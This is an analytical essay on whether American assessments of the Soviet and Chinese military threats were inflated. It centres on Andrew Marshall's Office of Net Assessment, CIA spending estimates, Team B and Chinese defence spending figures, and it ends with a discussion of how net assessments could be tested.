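After correcting its estimate of the level of Soviet spending, the CIA got the trend wrong. In the late 1970s it kept reporting that Soviet defence spending was growing at 4 to 5 per cent a year. In April 1981 it issued a study, based on more than 40 research projects, which concluded that spending would have to keep rising through the 1980s to pay for all the programmes under way.

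A 1982 review found that Soviet weapons procurement had been roughly flat since the mid-1970s, and that total defence spending had been growing much more slowly than the CIA had reported. The CIA announced this in 1983. The mistake was large, because spending that grows at 4.5 per cent a year rises by more than a third in seven years.

This was a clearer overstatement of the Soviet threat than anything in the dispute over the burden, since it concerned how many weapons Moscow was buying. It began when analysts saw many programmes in progress and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would pay for them all. The agency's conduct after the review is harder to excuse. Noren reports a great deal of resistance to the new estimates from senior people at the CIA and in the Department of Defense, as President Reagan's military build-up was gathering momentum. The published papers offered several possible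 explanations for the slowdown, including technical delays and perhaps a policy decision. The CIA never issued a later draft arguing that Soviet planners had most likely built the slower growth into their five-year plan.

Noren does not name ONA among those who resisted. The episode is still awkward for Marshall. He had told Congress in 1975 that the CIA's absolute figures deserved little confidence but its general trends seemed reliable, and the CIA got the trend wrong from about that year.

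### What came out after the Cold War

For years the Soviet government published a defence budget of 17 or 18 billion roubles, which no serious analyst believed. In 1989 it released a much higher figure. Harrison compares this with Western estimates for 1980, including those of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency and Dmitri Steinberg, who tried to reconstruct the hidden parts of the Soviet accounts.

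| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet government, as revised in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet government, as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

The CIA would have been closer to the truth before 1976 than afterwards if the revised Soviet figure were complete, but observers soon suspected that it wasn't. Two former Soviet officials later listed omissions, such as investment in the defence industry and stocks held for wartime mobilisation. Including them would have raised the burden for 1989 from 8.6 to about 10 per cent, the bottom of Marshall's range.

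Another source gives much higher figures for military spending than any in the table. In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of what appeared to be a secret Soviet report from January 1981. Wiles and Harrison concluded at the time that it was probably genuine, but Harrison warns that its history has a gap and its figures contain many puzzles.

*Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (Long, 2018) cites the Russian historian Irina Bystrova, who found that the Soviet military-industrial complex accounted for about 25 per cent of output in the 1980s. This share may not be the same as the defence burden, because Soviet defence plants also made civilian goods.

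The main Western estimates for 1980 therefore fall within Marshall's 10 to 20 per cent, but nobody has established the true figure. Part of the problem is deciding what to count as military spending. In 1986 the CIA raised its estimate for the late 1970s and early 1980s to between 16 and 18 per cent, partly by including the "cost of empire", meaning aid to Soviet allies and similar expenses. Wolf had developed this idea in research that ONA paid for. Marshall's defenders can fairly say that his office improved the estimate, since the empire did drain the Soviet economy. But some of the increase came from a broader definition of M, and none came from finding more Soviet weapons.

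### Marshall against Desch

In 2018, Marshall gave his own account of the dispute in an article with Abram Shulsky, a former Pentagon official. They acknowledged that the CIA had noticed the Soviet slowdown by the 1960s, but complained that its numbers "did not convey any sense of crisis", because the agency relied on inflated Soviet statistics and understated the defence burden.

Long, who began his career on a project that ONA sponsored, compares this account with one published the same year by the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Trachtenberg shows that economists at the CIA and in academia understood why Soviet growth was slowing and expected the problem to get worse without fundamental reform. Long finds the two accounts mostly fit together. The CIA described the decline well enough to be useful, and Marshall was right about the agency's early estimates of the burden.

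Desch is less generous to Marshall. In The National Interest, he argues that the CIA had the Soviet economy broadly right by the mid-1970s. He quotes a CIA study's claim that the agency's publications had by then made clear that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economic power. This is true, but it doesn't answer Marshall, because the CIA could be right that the Soviet economy would never overtake the American one and still be wrong about the share that went to the military. The agency doubled its estimate of that share in the middle of the decade for which Desch praises it.

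The CIA also had reason to think it was overrating Soviet living standards. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, one of its economists, went around Moscow in a headscarf and shabby clothes to see how ordinary people lived. She concluded that the agency's comparisons overstated how well Soviet consumers lived by much more than she had thought. Noren concedes that the comparisons of total output did not allow enough for the poor quality of Soviet goods. He thinks a realistic correction would lower an estimate of Soviet output from 50 per cent of American output to no less than 40 per cent.

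Desch makes two further criticisms that look weaker beside Marshall's 1975 paper. He says that Marshall consistently believed the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did, but Marshall argued there that the CIA had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet military production. Desch also cites Marshall's 1991 letter as proof that he relied on CIA figures when it suited him. But the letter concerned a report on "broad trends", and Marshall had said in 1975 that the figures were good for that purpose. Marshall was more consistent than Desch allows, even if he trusted the trends too much.

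Desch is more convincing when he doubts that the United States needed Marshall to discover Soviet weakness. In October 1981 the CIA's director sent Reagan a paper warning that slower growth would soon prevent Moscow from increasing investment, defence and living standards at the same time. In his diary in 1985, Reagan called the Soviet Union an economic "basket case". He could have reached that view from the CIA's figures, without ONA's higher ones.

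### Why compete so hard with a weakening rival?

If Marshall knew how weak the Warsaw Pact's armies and the Soviet economy were, Desch asks, why did he treat the threat as urgent? On the economy, Marshall could not have answered as easily as Team B, which saw no economic limit on Soviet strategic forces.

In *Knowing Your Enemy*, Balzer (2024), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, offers an answer on Marshall's behalf. He traces the idea to James Schlesinger, who worked with Marshall at RAND and later brought him to the Pentagon. By 1963 Schlesinger suspected that Soviet military spending might be too high to sustain. He wanted the United States to outlast the Soviet Union and, in the meantime, to encourage it to spend on things that threatened Americans less.

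Air defence was the favourite example. After the German invasion of 1941, Soviet leaders spent enormous sums defending their territory against air attack. American bombers that could fly close to the ground would make many of those defences obsolete. Soviet leaders would then feel obliged to replace them, leaving less to spend on missiles aimed at the United States. On this view, Soviet economic weakness was a reason to compete harder, because each such move would cost the Soviet Union more than it could easily afford.

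Marshall's defenders can add that a country in economic decline may stay dangerous for decades, because it keeps the weapons it already has even if slower growth limits how many more it can buy. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBMs by 1975, after a decade of slowing growth.

These are good reasons to compete, but they don't explain the urgency. If Moscow could not sustain its military burden, a slower and cheaper American effort might also have outlasted the Soviet Union. To justify hurrying, Marshall's defenders need to show that American pressure would speed up the Soviet decline enough to be worth the cost and the risk. The evidence for this is thin. The CIA's final estimates put defence at 14 to 16 per cent of Soviet output throughout the years 1960 to 1990, with no lasting jump during Reagan's build-up. Soviet defence spending did grow faster from 1985 to 1987, but Noren leaves open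 whether American spending was the cause. Harrison supposes that the military burden must have contributed to the Soviet collapse, but finds the evidence for this weaker than people often assume.

Even the example of air defence is weaker support for Marshall than it seems. By Balzer's own account, Soviet leaders put more resources into air defence than into strategic offensive forces from 1945 until the early 1960s, so they were already doing what Schlesinger wanted before he arrived at RAND.

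## Has China's military threat been overstated?

Marshall saw the Soviet Union as a poor country straining to keep up, and China has never fitted that description. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks military spending worldwide, estimated that China spent about 1.6 per cent of its output on defence in 2022, roughly a tenth of the CIA's final figure for the Soviet Union. China's economy also grew quickly for most of the period after 1990, so even those who exaggerated the threat were describing a rival that was getting stronger. Most of the critics accept this and object mainly to American claims about China's aims.

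### What Marshall's circle expected

In the summer of 1999 ONA sponsored a study called "Asia 2025", whose conclusions Thomas Ricks described in the *Washington Post* the following year. The participants expected a stable and powerful China to keep challenging the status quo in East Asia. They thought a weak and unstable China could be dangerous too, because its leaders might try to shore up their power with military adventures abroad. Either expectation is reasonable alone, but anyone who holds both should also say what kind of China would be reassuring.

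Desch accepts in The National Interest that China's rise is America's main strategic challenge of the century, but he argues that Marshall gets too much credit for seeing it, since plenty of other strategists reached the same conclusion without him. He also thinks Marshall misread the form the challenge would take. Marshall expected China to exploit a "revolution in military affairs", in which new technology such as precision weapons and computer networks would transform warfare. Desch instead sees China using the methods that weaker powers have always used against stronger ones. He also argues that Marshall's preoccupation with China and new technology led him to ignore terrorism before September 2001. These are fair criticisms of Marshall's priorities and reputation, but they don't show that he overestimated China's strength.

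One of Marshall's more alarming remarks about Chinese weapons was also fairly modest, and the evidence supported it. A writer who had briefly worked for him recalled, in an article excerpted on Michael Pillsbury's website, that Marshall told him in 2013 that Chinese missiles could sink an American aircraft carrier. China had by then begun to field a ballistic missile designed for that purpose. To hit a carrier, its forces would also have to find the ship, track it and get past its defences, which nobody has tried in a war, but Marshall said only that the missiles could do it.

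### The AirSea Battle dispute

In May 2010 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank that Krepinevich ran and ONA helped to fund, published a plan based on such worries. The concept was called AirSea Battle, and the Air Force and Navy were also developing it. The CSBA version began with a surprise Chinese missile attack on American bases and ships in the western Pacific. American forces would first have to survive the attack, then blind China's surveillance and communications networks and destroy its long-range missile launchers. Many of these networks and launchers are on the Chinese mainland. If the war dragged on, American forces would also cut off China's seaborne trade from a distance.

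Jonathan Pollack, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubted that China would launch such an attack, and asked in the *Washington Post* in 2012 in what imaginable circumstances it would. Other critics worried more about the American response. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, warned that strikes on the mainland could lead to nuclear war. This was a serious objection, because the same branch of China's armed forces operates both its conventional and nuclear missiles, and China's leaders might mistake an attack on the conventional missiles for an attack on the nuclear ones. Hammes proposed blockading China from a distance without striking the mainland.

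Pollack's objection was about Chinese intentions. Hammes objected to the American strategy, but he took Chinese missiles as seriously as CSBA did, which is partly why he wanted to fight farther away. CSBA can reply that planners have to prepare for attacks they think unlikely, and that China is less likely to attack if it expects American forces to survive. This is a reasonable defence of the opening scenario as a planning assumption, but it doesn't answer Hammes, because a plan can deter an attack and still make a war more dangerous if deterrence fails. The Pentagon dropped the name AirSea Battle in 2015 and folded the work into a broader concept.

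### How much does China spend?

Figures for Chinese military spending differ by a factor of three. China's official budget for 2022 was 1.45 trillion yuan, or about $230 billion. SIPRI's estimate for that year was $292 billion, which includes military items that China leaves out of the published budget. In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan said that American officials believed the true figure was probably close to $700 billion. In 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute published an estimate of $711 billion for 2022.

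Other estimates fall in between. In *Chinese Military Spending in Context*, William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, reports that the economist Peter Robertson adjusted for the prices each military pays and arrived at $476 billion for China in 2021, against $806 billion for the United States. Hartung considers such figures rough at best. In the *Texas National Security Review*, Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham estimated China's 2024 spending at about $470 billion.

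| Estimate | Year | Chinese spending | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2022 | $230 billion | Exchange rate |
| SIPRI | 2022 | $292 billion | Exchange rate |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | 2024 | about $470 billion | Adjusted for Chinese costs |
| Robertson | 2021 | $476 billion | Adjusted for Chinese costs |
| Eaglen | 2022 | $711 billion | Adjusted for Chinese costs |

A hypothetical budget shows how estimates of China's military spending can differ so widely. Suppose the official budget is 1.4 trillion yuan. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is $200 billion. But soldiers, food and buildings cost less in China than in America. If 4 yuan buy in China what a dollar buys in America, the same budget is worth $350 billion. An analyst may also find 400 billion yuan of military spending outside the official budget, on paramilitary police or weapons research, for instance. Converting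 the full 1.8 trillion at 4 yuan to the dollar gives $450 billion, more than twice the original figure for the same forces.

The market exchange rate makes Chinese military spending look too small, because it values a Chinese soldier at his low wage. Converting everything at 4 yuan to the dollar makes it look too large, because jet engines and advanced electronics aren't as cheap in China as labor is. If half of the original 1.4 trillion yuan went on goods that cost about the same everywhere, the correct figure would be $275 billion, not $350 billion. Dollar costing raised the estimated cost of Soviet forces for a similar reason.

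A comparison also needs to cover the same things on both sides. The American government pays for nuclear warheads through the Department of Energy and for veterans' care through another department. An analyst who adds every off-budget item for China but counts only the Pentagon's budget for the United States will understate the gap in spending. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham counted broadly on both sides. They put comparable American spending at about $1.3 trillion, so China spent a little over a third as much, compared with 59 per cent on Robertson's figures.

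The middle estimates are three years apart, so they agree less than they seem to. If Robertson's figure had grown as fast as China's official budget, at about 7 per cent a year, it would have reached roughly $580 billion by 2024. Even so, the claim that China spends nearly as much as the United States depends on generous choices about prices and which spending to count. That claim is the best example of threat inflation in the dispute over Chinese capabilities, at least when a politician gives the figure without explaining those choices.

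Military spending is a poor guide to who would win a war over Taiwan. The United States pays for forces around the world, while China can keep most of its forces near home. Allies could strengthen the American side, but nobody can be sure which of them would fight.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2020 the Pentagon told Congress that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and that it expected the number to at least double within ten years. In 2021, after independent researchers had found some 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs, the Pentagon forecast at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. The number doubled in about two years, to more than 400 in the Pentagon's 2022 report, and reached more than 600 in its 2024 report.

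The Pentagon said in its December 2025 report that China's nuclear stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because China was making warheads more slowly. It still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. That forecast may prove too high, as forecasts of Soviet weapons often did when analysts assumed that every programme would continue at full speed. But the Pentagon's 2020 forecast was too low, like American estimates of Soviet forces in the mid-1960s. China had kept a small nuclear force for decades, and analysts were slow to see that its leaders now wanted a much larger one.

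Phillip Karber, a former contractor of Marshall's, made the opposite mistake. Desch, writing in The National Interest, names him as one of the main recipients of ONA money during the Cold War. In 2011 Karber and his students at Georgetown University suggested that China might be hiding as many as 3,000 warheads in a network of tunnels. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced that number to old and unreliable sources, and in 2020 the Pentagon's count was less than a tenth of it. China had built the tunnels, but Karber had no good evidence that they held 3,000 warheads. His estimate counts against ONA's wider circle, though not against the office itself.

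China's other forces have also grown. The Pentagon's 2020 report listed more than 150 medium-range ballistic missiles, and its 2024 report listed about 1,300. By 2024 the Chinese navy had over 370 ships and submarines, while the American navy had fewer than 300. American ships are larger on average, and the United States has many more aircraft carriers, so comparing ship numbers alone exaggerates Chinese naval power. But the growth is real, and a planner who relied on the 2020 warhead forecast would have prepared for too small a force.

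### A secret plan?

The charge of inflation is more convincing when applied to China's aims. Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist, reported to Marshall at the Pentagon in the early 1990s. According to a newspaper obituary of Marshall, excerpted on Pillsbury's website (2019), Pillsbury advised and worked with Marshall throughout his career. Pillsbury wasn't always alarmed by Chinese strength. In 2003 he signed a Council on Foreign Relations task force report that judged China at least two decades behind the United States in military technology.

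In *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), Pillsbury argued that China had a secret strategy to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049, a century after the Communists took power. He thought Chinese hardliners had hidden this aim from Americans by presenting China as weak and friendly. The book was a bestseller and became popular with officials in the first Trump administration. In 2026 it was still on the reading list of the Secretary of the Air Force.

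Reviewers quickly questioned the evidence in Pillsbury's book. Mattis (2015), in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, found the evidence for hostile Chinese intentions vague and Pillsbury's use of it sloppy. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* faulted the history behind the argument. In a 2019 article in the journal *Survival*, Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston checked the book's sources and found that many did not support what Pillsbury said about them. This criticism was more damaging than a disagreement about China because readers can test it by looking up the same passages.

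*Numero Uno*, a favourable review of Pillsbury's work in the Washington Examiner, praises the quantity of declassified documents he uses and his accounts of interviews with senior defectors. Such sources can be valuable, but few readers can check what a defector said in a private interview, and a declassified American document is better evidence of what Americans believed than of what Chinese leaders had decided.

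Some scholars agree with much of Pillsbury's conclusion but reject how he reached it. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that China does have a strategy to displace American power. In an extract from the book on Pillsbury's website, Doshi calls the claim of a secret plan dating from 1949 somewhat overstated and says that Pillsbury relies in key places on personal authority and anecdote. Pillsbury could therefore be roughly right about China's ambitions and still have inflated the threat, because he was more certain of a secret plan than his evidence justified.

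He also judged his Chinese sources by a double standard, one of the signs of threat inflation on Kaufmann's list. He took the writings of Chinese hawks as evidence of the country's real strategy, but suspected that friendlier statements were part of the deception. Chinese officials, like those of other governments, sometimes deceive foreigners. But hawks in Beijing also have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning an argument or a larger budget, and they don't necessarily speak for the leadership.

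### What Chinese leaders say they want

Michael Swaine, then at the Quincy Institute, made the broadest version of the charge in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022). He argued that American assessments of China often rest on distorted evidence, hyperbolic language and worst-case assumptions, and that unofficial assessments were worse than official ones. He still thought that China was trying to weaken American influence in some areas and that it sometimes broke international norms.

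Swaine supports his case partly with psychological research showing that people notice evidence for what they already believe, that experts can easily imagine how a war might start, and that leaders tend to trust hawkish advisers over dovish ones. He admits that these findings cannot prove that Americans have inflated any particular threat. They also don't explain the 2020 warhead forecast, which was too low. They are more useful for explaining why leaders may, as Swaine also argues, exaggerate a threat that their own agencies have described accurately.

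His policy proposals also show that he disputes little about Chinese capabilities. He wanted the United States to adopt "active denial", meaning a force that could stop China from controlling the seas near its coast without trying to control them itself. He called attempts to restore American military predominance in Asia futile. His position makes sense only if China's forces have become hard to beat near China's coast.

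Swaine gives a good example of an overstated claim about China's aims. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that Chinese leaders had announced an ambition to create a sphere of influence in the Indo-Pacific and become the world's leading power. Swaine replied in the Quincy Institute's *Inflating China's Threat Risks Disaster for the United States* that no Chinese leader had ever said this so clearly. Xi Jinping probably came closest in his 2017 speech to the Communist Party congress, when he said that by the middle of the century China would be "a global leader" (in the official English translation) in national strength and international influence. Blinken might reasonably have inferred a larger ambition from this, but he said that Chinese leaders had announced it.

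China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), which had an obvious interest in the result, reported that a 2025 study by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan in *International Security* found no evidence in official Chinese sources that China wants world leadership. Words such as "hegemon" were largely absent from the *People's Daily* and the party journal *Qiushi*. That absence is weak evidence about China's ambitions, because Chinese officials have used "hegemony" for decades as an insult for what other powers do and would be unlikely to apply it to their own plans, whatever those were.

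The evidence is stronger for the study's other main finding, that China's core territorial concerns have stayed much the same as its power has grown. This counts against the idea that China's ambitions grow with its power. It is less reassuring for Taiwan, because Beijing has always claimed the island and is now much better equipped to attack it.

### The official view in 2026

American officials now describe China's aims more cautiously than Blinken did. The January 2026 National Defense Strategy ranks China second among its priorities, after defending the American homeland. According to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the strategy calls for deterring China through strength rather than confrontation and for more contact between the two militaries. The strategy still condemns China's "predatory" behaviour, but unlike the 2022 strategy, it doesn't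 mention Taiwan.

China's forces grew between the two strategies, so the milder language can't reflect a weaker rival. The change of administration is a likelier explanation, which suggests that the tone of a strategy document, alarming or calm, is a poor measure of the threat.

The Pentagon's report of December 2025 says that China's military build-up has left the American homeland increasingly vulnerable, and that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told his armed forces to be ready by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. Politicians and journalists often treat that year as the date of an invasion anyway.

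## Can a net assessment be shown to be wrong?

Everyone will know by January 2028 whether a forecast that China will invade Taiwan in 2027 was right. Desch complains that Marshall seldom offered anything so easy to check. In The National Interest, he suggests that net assessment may have survived for decades because it is "so oracular and nebulous". As an example of hedging, he cites Marshall's admission in 1999 that analysts still had no adequate models of information warfare, after almost twenty years of studying how technology was changing war. This is a poor example, since admitting ignorance is the opposite of false certainty. But the wider complaint is serious, because strategists can gain an undeserved reputation for foresight if nobody can show their judgments to be wrong.

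### Four ways to escape a test

The simplest way to make a net assessment unfalsifiable is to leave out the date or the probability. In its declassified report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B wrote that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war and "may feel that it is within their grasp". The team gave no year, and "may" could mean a chance of 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

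A forecast with a date can still be impossible to refute. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) mentions intelligence projections that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year in the mid-1970s, which would have given it roughly 7,000 a decade later, and in 1990 it declared about 6,600. That figure is still consistent with "as many as 14,000", because a low number cannot refute an upper limit unless the forecaster also says how likely the high numbers are.

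A judgment can also rest on a premise that has no end point, like Marshall's statement in 1972 that the arms competition was "for planning purposes, endless". If Moscow signed a treaty or cut its budget, an analyst could treat that as a pause in the competition. Thomas Skypek, who interviewed members of Marshall's staff, writes more generally in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010) that net assessors see relations between states as inherently competitive. Marshall's phrase "for planning purposes" does show that he was stating an assumption, and the competition with the Soviet Union ended in 1991. But its end did not count against the general premise, because analysts could apply that premise to the next rival.

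An assessment can also avoid being shown wrong by explaining away contrary evidence. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed in acting cautiously when the balance of power was against them and pressing their advantage when it was not, so it could treat both caution and boldness as confirming that Moscow had aggressive aims. The theory could be tested by measuring the balance of power without looking at Soviet behaviour, then checking whether Soviet leaders acted more boldly when it favoured them. Team B instead pointed to two recent cases of apparent boldness, in the Middle East and Angola.

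Finally, an office can withhold its assessments. Of about 25 assessments, Desch found only one that had been declassified, a 1992 report on the "military-technical revolution". The Pentagon does not appear to have released another since. It has released a log of contractors' studies (*OSD Net Assessment Reports*) and the title pages of others (*ONA Cover Sheets*). The studies cover subjects as varied as Chinese nationalism and the training of army officers. These documents show which studies Marshall paid for, but not what he told the secretary of defense.

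Marshall's recollections are now easier to find in *Reflections on net assessment*, a book of interviews with him (McKitrick and Angevine, 2022). But Schutte, who also interviewed Marshall, warns that oral history is subjective testimony, and memories recorded decades later can't show what an assessment said at the time. Schutte also reports that Watts and Andrew May, another of Marshall's associates, spent years getting Marshall's older RAND papers declassified. So although secrecy protects Marshall's reputation, these admirers have worked to reduce it.

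Secrecy weakens Desch's charge of vagueness too, because the classified assessments may have been full of dates and numbers.

### Team B and submarine detection

Submarines armed with nuclear missiles were the part of the American nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack, because the Soviet Union could not find them in the open ocean. Navies usually detect submarines by sound, and Soviet listening technology was behind America's. But Soviet scientists were also working on non-acoustic detection, which uses methods such as magnetism, radar and optics, as explained in *Status of Programs in Nonacoustic Antisubmarine Warfare Research* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. A submarine slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, for instance, and leaves a wake.

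From 1971 onwards, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets would not solve the problem of finding the submarines. In their 1975 estimate, they saw "little potential" for the Soviets to detect or track them in the open ocean during the next ten years. The agencies admitted that the Soviet research programme was vigorous and that they knew too little about it.

In the text that the CIA released, Team B attacked this forecast. It argued that Moscow urgently wanted to neutralise the submarines and had made a major commitment to non-acoustic research in the mid-1960s. Given this effort, the team found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more in the next few years. It did not suggest the more obvious explanation, that the technology didn't work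 well enough.

The team was reasonable to say that the Americans knew too little to rule out a Soviet success, and to ask for a thorough review by neutral scientists. But it also accused the agencies of implying that the chance was zero, when they had written "little potential". And it complained that a firm ten-year forecast was unusual in an intelligence estimate, though that forecast was the part of the dispute that events could most clearly refute.

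The ten years ended in 1985, and no public evidence shows that the Soviet Union had by then learned to find American missile submarines across the open ocean. In 1991 GAO was still describing the Pentagon's own work on non-acoustic detection as research. *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer*, a review of the technology, says that Cold War light and magnetic sensors were not sensitive enough.

The Soviets did build one non-acoustic device, which detected submarine wakes. International Business Times UK repeats a report that a Soviet submarine once followed an American one unnoticed for six days, and credits this device. If an early version was in service by 1976, Team B was literally correct that "some operational non-acoustic systems" existed. But following a nearby wake is much easier than finding a submarine somewhere in an ocean. The doubts in a 1970s American intelligence report, quoted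 in the same article, were only about whether such methods would work at long range. Team B never said what its suspected system could do, so even a short-range device could seem to prove it right.

The CIA handled a similar uncertainty better. Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, which pass easily through water but are extremely hard to detect. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) recounts that the agency had no evidence of a Soviet antineutrino detector but did not rule one out. Keeping a possibility open is sensible, but Team B went further and treated the missing evidence as a hint that the system existed.

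Marshall was one of six experts who briefed the team, but the only outside help the team acknowledged on submarines came from John Prisley, a retired Navy captain. ONA therefore can't be blamed for the argument.

### Why silence has to count against the claim

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability when new evidence arrives. Let S mean that the Soviets have deployed a secret detection system, and N that American intelligence sees no sign of one. The rule is:

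P(S given N) = P(N given S) × P(S) / [P(N given S) × P(S) + P(N given not S) × P(not S)]

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the system is as likely to exist as not, so P(S) is 50 per cent. The Soviets are very good at keeping secrets, so if the system exists there is a 90 per cent chance that she sees nothing. If it doesn't exist, she is certain to see nothing. Then:

P(S given N) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 47 per cent

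It may be easier to imagine 200 possible worlds. The system exists in 100 of them, and the analyst sees nothing in 90 of those. She also sees nothing in the 100 worlds without it. So if she sees nothing, she is in one of 190 worlds, and the system exists in 90 of them.

Her belief falls only a little, because she expected the Soviets to hide the system well. If they could hide it perfectly, her belief would stay at 50 per cent. On these assumptions, finding nothing cannot raise it, however secretive they are. Ten independent searches that all found nothing would lower it to 26 per cent. Real searches would lower it less, because they are not fully independent: a disguise that works one year will probably work the next.

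Silence can be evidence that something exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. His inference was sound because the papers were more likely to disappear if there was a secret project than if there was none. Team B had no comparable evidence, because it was arguing from Soviet research that Americans could still see.

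Heavy Soviet spending was a good reason to take the possibility seriously, and might have justified a starting probability of 50 per cent instead of, say, 20. But Team B used the spending twice, first to conclude that a system should have appeared by 1976, and then, when none had, to make the absence look suspicious.

### When the threat does not appear

Even a clear warning can be hard to test if the government acts on it. If the danger doesn't arrive, the analyst can say that the response deterred it. Team B raised the possibility of a Soviet threat that would peak between 1980 and 1983. American military spending rose sharply in those years, and the Soviet Union did not attack NATO. A defender of Team B can say that the spending prevented an attack, while a critic can say that Moscow never intended one.

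Peace is about equally likely under both explanations, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the Soviet Union would have done without the American response.

The order of events is one kind of evidence. Soviet weapons procurement had levelled off by the mid-1970s, so Reagan's build-up can't have caused that slowdown. Better evidence would be a Soviet document showing that leaders had adopted an aggressive plan and then dropped it because of American actions. Historians can also check whether Moscow gained anything from Soviet programmes that the United States never answered.

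Analysts rarely wrote down beforehand what they expected Moscow to do if the United States did nothing, though this would also have helped to test their assessments. In Haines and Leggett's volume on the CIA's record, Garthoff observes that estimates almost never treated Soviet plans as something American policy could change.

Marshall's office did collect some of the right evidence after the Cold War. It paid for interviews with former Soviet officers and officials about what they had really been planning, reported in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* recounts one finding, that the defence industry had driven the build-up more than the high command had. American analysts missed this and exaggerated how aggressive Soviet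 intentions were.

This counts in Marshall's favour, because an office determined never to be wrong would be unlikely to pay for such a study. The finding also makes it less likely that American policy restrained the Soviet build-up, since factory managers who wanted orders would have kept asking for them anyway. According to the National Security Archive, Marshall was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role. He may have had good reason, since retired Soviet officers would be likely to blame industry before themselves. But his doubts would be more convincing if he had said before the interviews which answers would change his mind.

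### The case for not predicting

Marshall's defenders think he shouldn't be judged as a forecaster. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century*, an admiring essay published after his death in 2019, he considered predictions a dangerous foundation for national security because so many had failed. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, an advocate of globalisation predicted that American sanctions would make the country's debt so expensive that it would have to give up the weapons, which it still has. Marshall thought this kind of thinking would get the world into trouble. He often said that the big danger was thoughtlessness, and he wanted officials to consider a wider range of possible futures.

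Two of Marshall's former assistants, both quoted by Skypek, define net assessment in ways that don't require forecasts. Eliot Cohen called it the appraisal of military balances, and Stephen Rosen called it the analysis of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Skypek also cites Marshall's memos and a practical guide by the scholar Paul Bracken for the view that net assessment offers diagnosis instead of prescription. On this view, an assessment is good if it helps the secretary of defense make better decisions. For example, asking how long NATO's ammunition would last could lead the secretary to discover and fix a shortage, which would be useful even if war never came.

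This is a good argument against relying on a single forecast, and the low American forecasts of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s support it. But an analyst can describe several futures and still say how likely she thinks each is. If she doesn't, the secretary has no way to decide how much of his budget to spend preparing for each one, and he may spend too much on the most frightening.

Skypek describes scenarios and wargames as ways for net assessors to test their hypotheses, often by imagining how a military balance could change over 20 to 25 years. A wargame can reveal that a plan is unworkable or that the planners assumed the enemy thinks as they do, but it can't show what the real enemy will do, because the people playing the enemy are usually Americans acting on their own beliefs about how it would act.

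Marshall's defenders also credit him for predictions he supposedly didn't make. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay says that the trends he saw have shaped today's world, and Krepinevich and Watts praise his "uncanny ability" to see into the long-term future. He can have a good record of prediction only if he made predictions, and in that case his admirers have to count the misses as well as the hits.

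Judging the office by its effect on decisions would be fairer, but that requires evidence about those decisions. Desch searched the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall served and found only two mentions of him, a perfunctory one by Harold Brown and a warm one by Donald Rumsfeld. This is weak evidence against him, since memoirs leave out much classified work. Still, his defenders need better evidence than his reputation, such as a dated record of a secretary changing a decision after reading an assessment.

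Marshall himself used outcomes to judge other people's methods. In a 1966 paper he cited Germany's rapid defeat of France and Britain in 1940 to show that two sides with equal forces need not fight to a stalemate. That was a sensible way to expose the weakness of counting tanks and divisions, and there is no reason to exempt net assessment from the same test.

### How doctors check a diagnosis

The comparison with medicine supports the defenders up to a point. A doctor can diagnose appendicitis without predicting when the patient will recover, and may leave the treatment to someone else. But if a surgeon removes the appendix, a pathologist can examine it and find that it was healthy. Biopsies, later scans and autopsies also reveal mistaken diagnoses. A doctor who asked excellent questions but was often wrong about the disease would soon lose a good reputation.

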